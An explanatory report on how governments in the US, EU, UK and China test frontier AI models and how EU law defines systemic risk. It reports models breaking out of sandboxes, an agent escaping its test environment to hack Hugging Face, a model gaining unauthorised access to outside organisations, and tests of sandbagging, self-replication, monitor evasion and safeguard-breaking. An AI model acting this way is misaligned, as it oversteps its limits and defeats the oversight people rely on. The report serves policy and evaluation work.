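# Government benchmarks for frontier AI models and guidelines for evaluating systemic risk

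## What are benchmarks, evaluations and systemic risk?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and elsewhere test these models, and officials have begun to write guidance on how to judge whether a model could endanger society. The terms used in this work come partly from computer science and partly from law, and some have more than one meaning. What one document calls a "benchmark", another may call an "evaluation". "Systemic risk" has a newer and narrower meaning in European Union law than in finance.

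### Models, systems and tests

A model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A system is the product a company builds on the model, including its tools, instructions, filters and monitoring. The EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI across the Union, distinguishes the two. Under *Recital 97*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, models are essential components of systems but need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. The distinction matters legally because, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out, frameworks like the AI Act try to give model providers and system providers separate duties. It also matters for testing, since one model can behave very differently in two products.

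An evaluation is any structured way of gathering evidence about what an AI model or system can do, tends to do, or causes. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that models can be compared. Five hundred chemistry questions with an answer key are a benchmark, but a chemist spending a week probing a model for dangerous advice is not, because another chemist would ask different questions. Both are evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses several methods together. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists automated question sets, tasks in which a model works through many steps with software tools, probing by experts ("red teaming"), and studies of uplift, the improvement that an AI system brings, which compare people who have AI help with people who have only existing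 tools such as internet search.

Benchmarks take the fewest resources to repeat of these methods, which explains much of their popularity. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends them in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective. Organisations also use the terms differently. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of ten government members, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks. According to a footnote, others call such a set a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity.

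A score also needs a point of comparison. Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that 90% on a test may be excellent or merely good, and that a "human level" figure helps only if the reader knows whether the humans were specialists or undergraduates and how long they had to complete the test.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A test can measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Two versions of a model can have the same capabilities but different safeguards. For example, the US company Anthropic offers two versions of a model that finds flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations with beneficial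 work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get its best performance. Here it includes finding vulnerabilities (flaws that let an intruder in) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of those flaws). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to produce an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The same skill can help an engineer repair a flaw or a criminal exploit it. Testers have to draw out a model's capability with better prompts, more tools or more computing time, a process called elicitation. A careless test may show much less than the model can do.

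Propensity is what a model tends to do without being pushed, such as deceive its user or take unauthorised actions. An evaluator can test for it by giving the model a job in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and watching whether it stays inside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model was less inclined to break out than before in Anthropic's controlled tests. It had also become better at discovering vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). A bug-hunting benchmark would have registered only the improvement in discovering vulnerabilities. The sandbox result does not show what the model would do if a user ordered it to break into something.

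Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model's capabilities for harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and checking who holds an account. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported in June that Fable 5 used classifiers, programs that sort incoming requests, to flag those about cyberattacks and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 kept its cyber capabilities available to vetted users.

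Under this arrangement, anyone who runs a hacking benchmark on Fable 5 will get some of the answers from Opus 4.8, so the score describes the product and probably understates the model's capability. To measure that capability, testers need access to Mythos or a way around the filter, which is why the AI Security Institute counts breaking safeguards among its elicitation methods. Testing how well the public is protected requires using Fable and trying hard to defeat its filter.

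Safeguard figures are easy to misread too. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. These claims are compatible, because a filter that blocks less may simply have stopped blocking honest programmers. But it may also be letting more attackers through. The number of blocked requests doesn't show which is happening, so an evaluator needs to count both the harmless requests that the filter blocked and the harmful ones that it missed.

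None of these results measures harm. To connect them to harm, evaluators use a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to a particular harm. For example, an inexperienced criminal might target an electricity company. The AI model finds a flaw in the company's software and writes code to exploit it. The criminal moves from the office network to the machines that control supply, the staff notice too late, and the power goes out. Some of these steps depend on the AI model, others on the criminal or the company.

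The AI Security Institute calls this work risk modelling and holds that evaluation results cannot be turned into risk assessments without it. The threat model also shapes the test. If the feared attacker is a beginner, the prompts should read like a beginner's. The institute found that performance varies greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor result at one step is weak evidence about the next. In the Windows case, where the flaw was already public, the danger depends largely on how fast owners install the patch, which no test of Mythos can measure.

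### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the providers of models "with systemic risk". *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and point 65 sets several conditions for a risk to be systemic.

- The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This yardstick moves every time a better model appears.
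- It must have a significant impact on the Union market. Reach is one possible ground for that: very many people or businesses use the models.
- The alternative ground is harm, either actual or reasonably foreseeable, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- The risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, that is, from the model into the products and services that other companies build on it.

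In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) consider three readings of "specific" in the Act's definition of systemic risk. If it meant a category of risk found only in the best models, almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If it meant any risk from a capability that the best models have, even one they share with lesser models, then false statements and large-scale discrimination would count. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh would like a definition this broad, but they conclude that the Act's structure supports a reading between these two, in which the risk must be markedly greater in the most advanced models than in the rest, so a risk that is high but about equal in old and new models would not count.

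On that reading, testing a single model is useful. Suppose that a new model finds exploitable flaws in hospital software, and that last year's models miss most of them when evaluators run the same tasks. The difference is direct evidence that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A threat model then explains how the flaws could endanger patients, and a list of the coding assistants that other firms have built on the model shows how the capability could spread. *Recital 110* of the Act includes the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities among its examples, and treats systemic risk as growing with both capability and reach. A benchmark measures only capability, so somebody has to count users to measure reach.

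In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research service, Vanschoren (2025) argues that high capability does not equal high risk, and that a model somewhat behind the frontier may still have dangerous propensities. He recommends using benchmarks of harmful behaviour alongside capability benchmarks, though he acknowledges that the behaviour benchmarks are immature and cover only some of the harms.

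### Systemic risk in the wide sense

Economists used the term "systemic risk" long before AI lawyers did. In the bank runs of the 1930s, the failure of a local bank could bring down others that were sound until their depositors panicked. Hacker and colleagues trace the idea from there to a much-cited definition by Kaufman and Scott, who describe systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system" as opposed to its parts. After the 2008 crisis, Schwarcz emphasised the chain reaction in which one event causes successive losses from institution to institution. Electricity grids can fail in a similar way. When one line fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. In each case the danger comes from the connections, so checking every bank or line separately could miss it.

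Suppose ten banks each use an AI trading model that misreads the market and sells heavily on one day in a hundred. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten sell on the same day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 10²⁰. If the models learned from the same data and share the same flaw, they all sell together on one day in a hundred, and prices may collapse. An evaluator who tests any one of the models finds a 1% error rate in both cases. The risk of a crash depends on how correlated the models' errors are, which the evaluator can't measure by testing one model alone.

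Herding of this kind is one of four levels of systemic risk from AI that Hacker and colleagues identify. The others are a single model that hundreds of services depend on, models inside large platforms whose recommendations amplify the models' output, and models inside institutions such as police forces or lenders. The case of the single dominant model shows that the two senses overlap. Testing such a model may well show that it is biased against some job applicants, but not that half the employers in a country rely on it.

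The same paper argues that the AI Act's definition is too narrow. A model can lose its "most advanced" status while its users and the damage it can do stay the same. Image generators well behind the frontier have produced sexualised fake pictures of real people on a large scale. The paper accepts that a legislature may have good reasons to confine duties to a few models, such as sparing small firms or drawing a clear line, but it argues that the Act should present this as a choice about whom to regulate, not as a fact about where systemic risk comes from. The criticism is fair to the wording of Article 3, though other official texts are looser. Recital 110 includes an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city, and the European Commission, in its published FAQ, extends systemic risk to other models with an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced.

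### Why governments want tests of their own

Developers already test their models extensively, but they have a financial interest in the results. The AI Security Institute gives independence from such conflicts of interest as a main reason for outside testing, though it considers the science too young to certify any system as safe. Developers also tune their models to tests they know, so an auditor may have to keep some tests private, as Manheim observes. A detailed threat model often requires sensitive information about hostile groups and their methods, which a state body can build into its tests and a company may never see. Finally, legal duties need a measurable trigger. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, assessed with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". For now, the Act also presumes that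 a model has such capabilities if its training computation exceeds a set amount, and it requires the Commission to update that threshold and supplement the benchmarks as the technology changes.

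## Which governments are building tests for frontier models, and what do the results decide?

The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China all test frontier models or are preparing to, and a ten-member international network that includes the EU compares methods. The programmes differ most in what happens after a test. In the EU, evidence about a model's capabilities can place legal duties on its provider, backed by heavy fines. In the United States, a secret score on hacking tasks determines which models the government asks to see before release, though developers may, at least formally, refuse. The British institute cannot delay a release, and China was still seeking partners for its benchmark in July 2026.

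| Programme | Who runs it | What it tests | Output so far | What follows from a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US classified benchmarking | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides; other agencies help | Advanced cyber capabilities | A classified threshold and an unpublished framework | The model becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government early access |
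| CAISSI (US) | NIST, the standards agency | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models | Testing agreements, model assessments, draft guidance | No legal effect |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Systemic risks, mostly through tests by the providers | A Code of Practice and formal requests for information | Legal duties, fines and, at the extreme, recall |
| AISI (UK) | The British government | Cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards, effects on society | Tests of more than 30 systems and a public trends report | Evidence for ministers and developers; no legal effect |
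| Chinese benchmark | A research centre under the industry ministry | Content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy, trustworthiness | A call for partners | Support for compliance; no announced pass mark |
| The Network | Ten members' institutes and offices | Evaluation methods | Joint tests and shared guidance | None |

### The classified benchmark in the United States

The American programme grew out of one model, Mythos. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos's cyber abilities made it a serious hacking risk, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which mostly gives federal agencies a list of tasks with deadlines.

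Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

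The order does not define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The threshold is also classified, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model exceeds it. The order's subject matter is narrow, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would presumably fall below the threshold even if it gave expert help with a pathogen or deceived its users.

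The same agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies as covered. The developer can then give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days", and the two sides can choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Under the order, officials should also help organisations including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools, so that they can find their own weaknesses first.

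Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to those other trusted partners, though press accounts usually describe them just as a period before release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could start testing around the end of January. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may still be too short to identify the risks, and that developers may decline to take part. Section 3 also states that its provisions may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

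The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The final version should cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property while the government holds a model. The public can't check this, because the White House decided to share the details only with participating companies, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported a day later. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found the framework still unpublished in mid-October. The best public clue to its content may be a remark in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that people expected it to mirror evaluations already under way.

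It is also unclear how many developers have joined. In August, the NSA's deputy director did not name the participants (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Chinese developers are unlikely to be among them. The framework depends on companies that want to be on good terms with Washington, a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), and it explicitly exempts open models once they are released. If a Chinese company publicly releases a model's weights, American officials will probably first test it on the same day as everyone else.

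### How voluntary is the American framework?

The order sets no penalty for refusing, but events in the same month made refusal look risky. On 12 June the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both, according to the Center for American Progress. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

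The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concludes that the United States now has a de facto licensing system. Its article and Conner's have the same author, so they are not independent sources. The facts support part of the conclusion. A company that has seen the government pull a rival's product has good reason to cooperate, even if the order calls cooperation voluntary. But no score under the new benchmark could have decided either case, because the agencies had until August to build it and the measure against Anthropic rested on export law. The think tank acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that nobody outside the government can see the standard a model has to meet.

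### CAISSI's changes of name and task

The United States has a testing body inside NIST. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, it began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden's executive order on AI, with a mandate to develop benchmarks for risk assessment and promote good practice. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. That June, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

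The centre's latest change, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), seems to be only a change of name. An older description on a partner's page, Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, identifies the centre as industry's main contact in government for testing "commercial AI systems". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now uses the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". Nothing in the mandate restricts the centre to systems more intelligent than people.

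CAISI's mandate shows how far the work has moved since 2023. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, under voluntary agreements with developers. It also assesses foreign systems, checks them for backdoors, follows the international competition and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The first focus area that NIST (2026) listed in March is the spread of AI through the US economy. The centre therefore both tests American models and advocates for their makers overseas. This may make developers more willing to hand over unreleased models, though foreign regulators may find its verdicts harder to accept.

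Access to models has grown over the same period. Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive major new models before and after their release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In 2026 the centre added partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

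In June, officials told the centre to pause public reports of its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. But the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The centre is also writing guidance. NIST announced that a draft on how to measure uplift is open for comment until February 2027.

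Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and NIST is only consulted. CAISSI's findings can influence that decision, since its mandate includes developing evaluation methods with the intelligence agencies. A company deciding whether to adopt a Chinese model can also use the findings, but no rule requires anyone to act on them.

### How the EU classifies a model

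The AI Act, by contrast, first classifies a model as having systemic risk, and most of the testing follows from that classification. Its rules apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based, so they cover American and Chinese companies too (Article 2, as reproduced with the July 2026 amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

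The computing threshold in Article 51, above which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities, is 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications that a computer performs during training. Engineers estimate the total for a standard language model with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. With 70 billion parameters and the same data, the total is 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below it. A provider can calculate this total before training starts, when there is no model to benchmark yet.

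Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation at the earliest. The Commission must publish and update a list of the models in the class.

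For designations the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used for training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
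- reach in the internal market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access
- the number of registered end-users

The annex names no benchmark or score. Benchmarks matter most for models that the computing threshold misses. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model above had been trained on the answers of a much larger model and matched it on hard tasks. Its training computation would not trigger the presumption, so test results would be the Commission's best ground for designating it. For models above the threshold, benchmarks could help a provider argue that its model is harmless, though the burden of proof is on the provider.

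Article 55 requires the provider to do four things: (1) evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses and documenting the results; (2) assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level; (3) track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay; and (4) protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice as a way to meet these duties, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The range of risks is much wider than in the American order. Besides hacking, it includes disasters involving chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear material, models that escape human control, the manipulation of people and damage to fundamental rights, according to the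 European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations and require a provider to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", meetings in which officials and providers go over the provider's practices, and to use its formal powers if those fall short. It gets scientific help from a panel of 60 independent experts and from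 a lead adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, whose duties include model testing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In September, a Commission spokesman answering a question about incidents with OpenAI's agents raised the possibility of restricting or recalling models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

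Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to those incidents, in which an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. The dispute is probably over Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If the exemption covers such accidents, a model could do serious damage during tests that the Act requires, and the office would need another ground for acting. The formal steps known so far are requests for information, so nobody yet knows how bad an evaluation result must be before the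 Commission restricts a model.

### Voluntary testing in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has the longest public record of results. It has no power to compel anyone, and has tested models since November 2023 with their developers' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on work with more than 30 systems. The institute withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse.

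In cybersecurity, models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. One model became the first to complete a task that normally requires an expert with ten years of experience. The length of the cyber tasks models could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the success rate of the best models rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. On simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although the institute had seen no evidence of a model attempting this spontaneously.

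Models beat the institute's expert baseline in biology by up to 60%, but the experts, most of whom had doctorates, had answered only 38% of the questions correctly, so the top model score was about 61%. In another experiment, people without a scientific background tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in success rates would be smaller than that ratio of odds suggests. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate. That is still a large effect, though a feasible protocol is only one step towards a working experiment.

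The institute also attacked the models' safeguards and found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but the effort required varied widely. For certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as another's, though the two models were released only six months apart.

The institute presents the report as a picture of trends and does not compare named models or developers, so a ministry or company cannot use it to judge a particular model. The data also stop in October 2025, so the scores describe models more than a year old. The government can use the tests as early warning of where capabilities are heading, and a developer can use them to find where its safeguards fail while there is still time to repair them. In October 2026 the institute added a paper on technical best practice, which extends its influence to evaluators elsewhere.

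Germany is taking the same approach. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up a German AI Security Institute, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research organisation. The government wants its own capacity to understand what frontier models can do, even though the EU's AI Office holds the enforcement powers.

### China's benchmark and its 31 risks

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began building a safety benchmark in July 2026. A research centre under the ministry invited companies and experts to help, saying that existing frameworks no longer met the needs of safety governance, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories and score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness.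 Its methods include stress tests with human oversight and fuzzing, which automatically feeds a system random or malformed inputs until something breaks. The stated targets are false answers, data leaks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training).

Chen's account mentions no test of whether a model can help build a weapon, break into a network or escape human control. A newspaper summary could have left such tests out, but 31 is also the number of risks listed in an appendix to *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which China's standards committee TC260 published in 2024. The list has five categories, which are content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive services. If the new benchmark uses that list, as seems likely,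 it will measure mainly what a chatbot writes, and a model could pass even if it is very good at hacking.

The second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the July benchmark seems to have a more ordinary purpose. The research centre wants a standardised platform to help industry comply with the rules, which are largely about content. It has announced no pass mark and no penalty for a low score.

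### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The founders agreed to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and to include countries at different stages of development. In the network's first joint exercise, testers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, and compared how their methods affected the results.

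In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The official explanation was that the new name describes the work better, and it does, since the members mostly compare ways of testing. Politics probably played a part too, since the network's two most prominent members, Britain and the United States, had both dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names earlier that year.

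The members' 2026 guidance on automated evaluation gives institutes a common approach to designing and reporting tests, but it sets no common limit on models' capabilities. Such a limit would be hard to negotiate while CAISI has instructions to resist foreign regulation and the AI Office has a regulation to enforce. The exchange of models is also uncertain. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a "trusted partner" under the American framework, and in October Conner was still asking whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with other governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to the American models that it most needs to test.

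## What would a government benchmark need to measure?

The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed public list of what tests for systemic risk should cover. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that, under the Code, a provider identifies the systemic risks its model could pose, based on the model's capabilities and likely uses. Whatever it finds, the provider must also assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

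Model evaluations are only one of five parts of the analysis the Code requires for each risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The provider also gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, models the risk, estimates it, and monitors the model after release. It then uses its own criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Some companies track fewer risks. Microsoft's safety framework tracks CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft for leaving out persuasion and loss of control without a stronger justification. A government that relied on companies' results would miss the same risks.

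For each risk, a government needs evidence about a model's capability, propensity and safeguards. Suppose model A cannot write an attack program, while model B can but refuses every request. Both score zero on a count of harmful answers. But if thieves copied model B and trained it to stop refusing, they could use it to write attack programs, which they could not do with a copy of model A.

| Risk | Capability | Propensity | Safeguards |
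|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Finding flaws, writing working exploits, carrying an intrusion through many steps | Breaking into systems without an instruction to do so | Filters that stop attackers but let defenders work; checks on account holders |
| CBRN weapons | Planning and correcting laboratory work, beyond recalling facts | Helping even when the user's purpose is plainly harmful | Refusals and filters that withstand experts; protection against theft of the model |
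| Loss of control | Long unsupervised work, AI research, self-copying, evading monitors | Deceiving overseers, resisting correction, seeking more access than the job requires | Monitoring that catches such behaviour; limits on permissions; a working shutdown |
| Harmful manipulation | Changing what real people believe or do, over long conversations and at scale | Deceiving or pressuring users to reach an ordinary goal | Detection of coordinated campaigns; limits on bulk use |

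### Cyber offence

Tests of hacking are more mature than tests for the other risks, largely because an exploit either works or doesn't, so a computer can mark them. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), a test suite from November, has three levels of cyber task. Models answer multiple-choice questions about security, play capture-the-flag, in which they break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, and write exploits, which an automated grader compiles and runs against the target program. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) defends this kind of test on policy grounds, since a working exploit is direct evidence of danger and the computing power used in training is only a proxy for it.

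Other benchmarks in this field measure how readily a model abuses a tool for running code, or how easily an outsider can hijack the model with instructions hidden in text or images. Vanschoren considers Meta's CyberSecEval collection mature.

Public scores for the strongest models of 2026 are scarce. The American threshold is classified, and the UK AI Security Institute's published figures end in October 2025. By mid-2025, the best models completed half of the cyber tasks that take an expert over an hour. In early 2023, the best models reached that success rate only on tasks of less than ten minutes. Anthropic's 31-minute Windows exploit suggests that models' cyber capability is now much higher, but it is a single result from the developer's own tests.

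Practice targets leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult. Designers plant a flaw in every exercise, whereas a real attacker may search for weeks and find nothing useful. Usually nobody is defending the practice system either, so a clumsy intruder scores as well as a stealthy one. The institute also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through. These are closer to a real intrusion, but they still can't show how quickly a particular hospital would notice an attack and restore its systems.

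### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Knowing about a dangerous substance is very different from being able to make it, and the simplest tests measure only knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for example, tests for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The LLM Mirage* argues that a CBRN benchmark should test whether a model can design something workable. The November test suite covers the range between these, with tasks that require a model to recognise hazards, diagnose what is happening in a hazardous situation, and design a procedure.

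The British institute tests applied skill in more depth. It has more than 280 open-ended questions each for chemistry and biology, and experts scored only 48% on the chemistry set. The institute also grades model-written laboratory procedures from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means that an essential component is missing. To check the grades, it had some of the procedures carried out in a laboratory. When experiments went wrong, the best models gave advice up to 90% better than that of human experts. But on one genetic engineering design task, they struggled to assemble the whole design even though they could find the necessary pieces online.

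These tests cover only chemistry and biology. Nuclear and radiological weapons seem to get much less attention in public benchmarks, perhaps because the main obstacle to making them is obtaining the material. Written tests also leave out money, equipment, manual skill and the risk of being caught. Studies of human uplift can cover some of these factors.

Vanschoren notes that researchers have begun to examine modified systems that lack guardrails. This work matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can modify it.

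### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. For this to happen, a model would need skills such as working for long periods without help, copying itself to other computers or hiding its actions from monitors, but it would not have to be malicious. A government would want to know when these skills appear and whether the model uses them unprompted.

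The British institute tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Some models managed it when testers told them to, but the institute found no evidence of spontaneous attempts. That is reassuring about models' propensity to sandbag up to October 2025, but less so about the tests, because a model that can sandbag could hide other skills too. The November suite divides the evasion of monitoring into five aspects, from noticing that oversight exists to actively dismantling it. Such a scale is more useful for early warning than a pass or fail, since officials could act while models are still at the lower end.

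AI could also add to the risk by speeding up AI research, because capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can test them. A benchmark cannot easily measure this from outside a company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied it at Anthropic with unusually deep access. METR's estimate, as reported in the news, was up to a doubling of the pace of progress. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore have METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning behind them.

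### METR's time horizon

METR also produces the best-known measure of autonomy, the time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times people on them. It then runs models on the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In a simple form, the curve is

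P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

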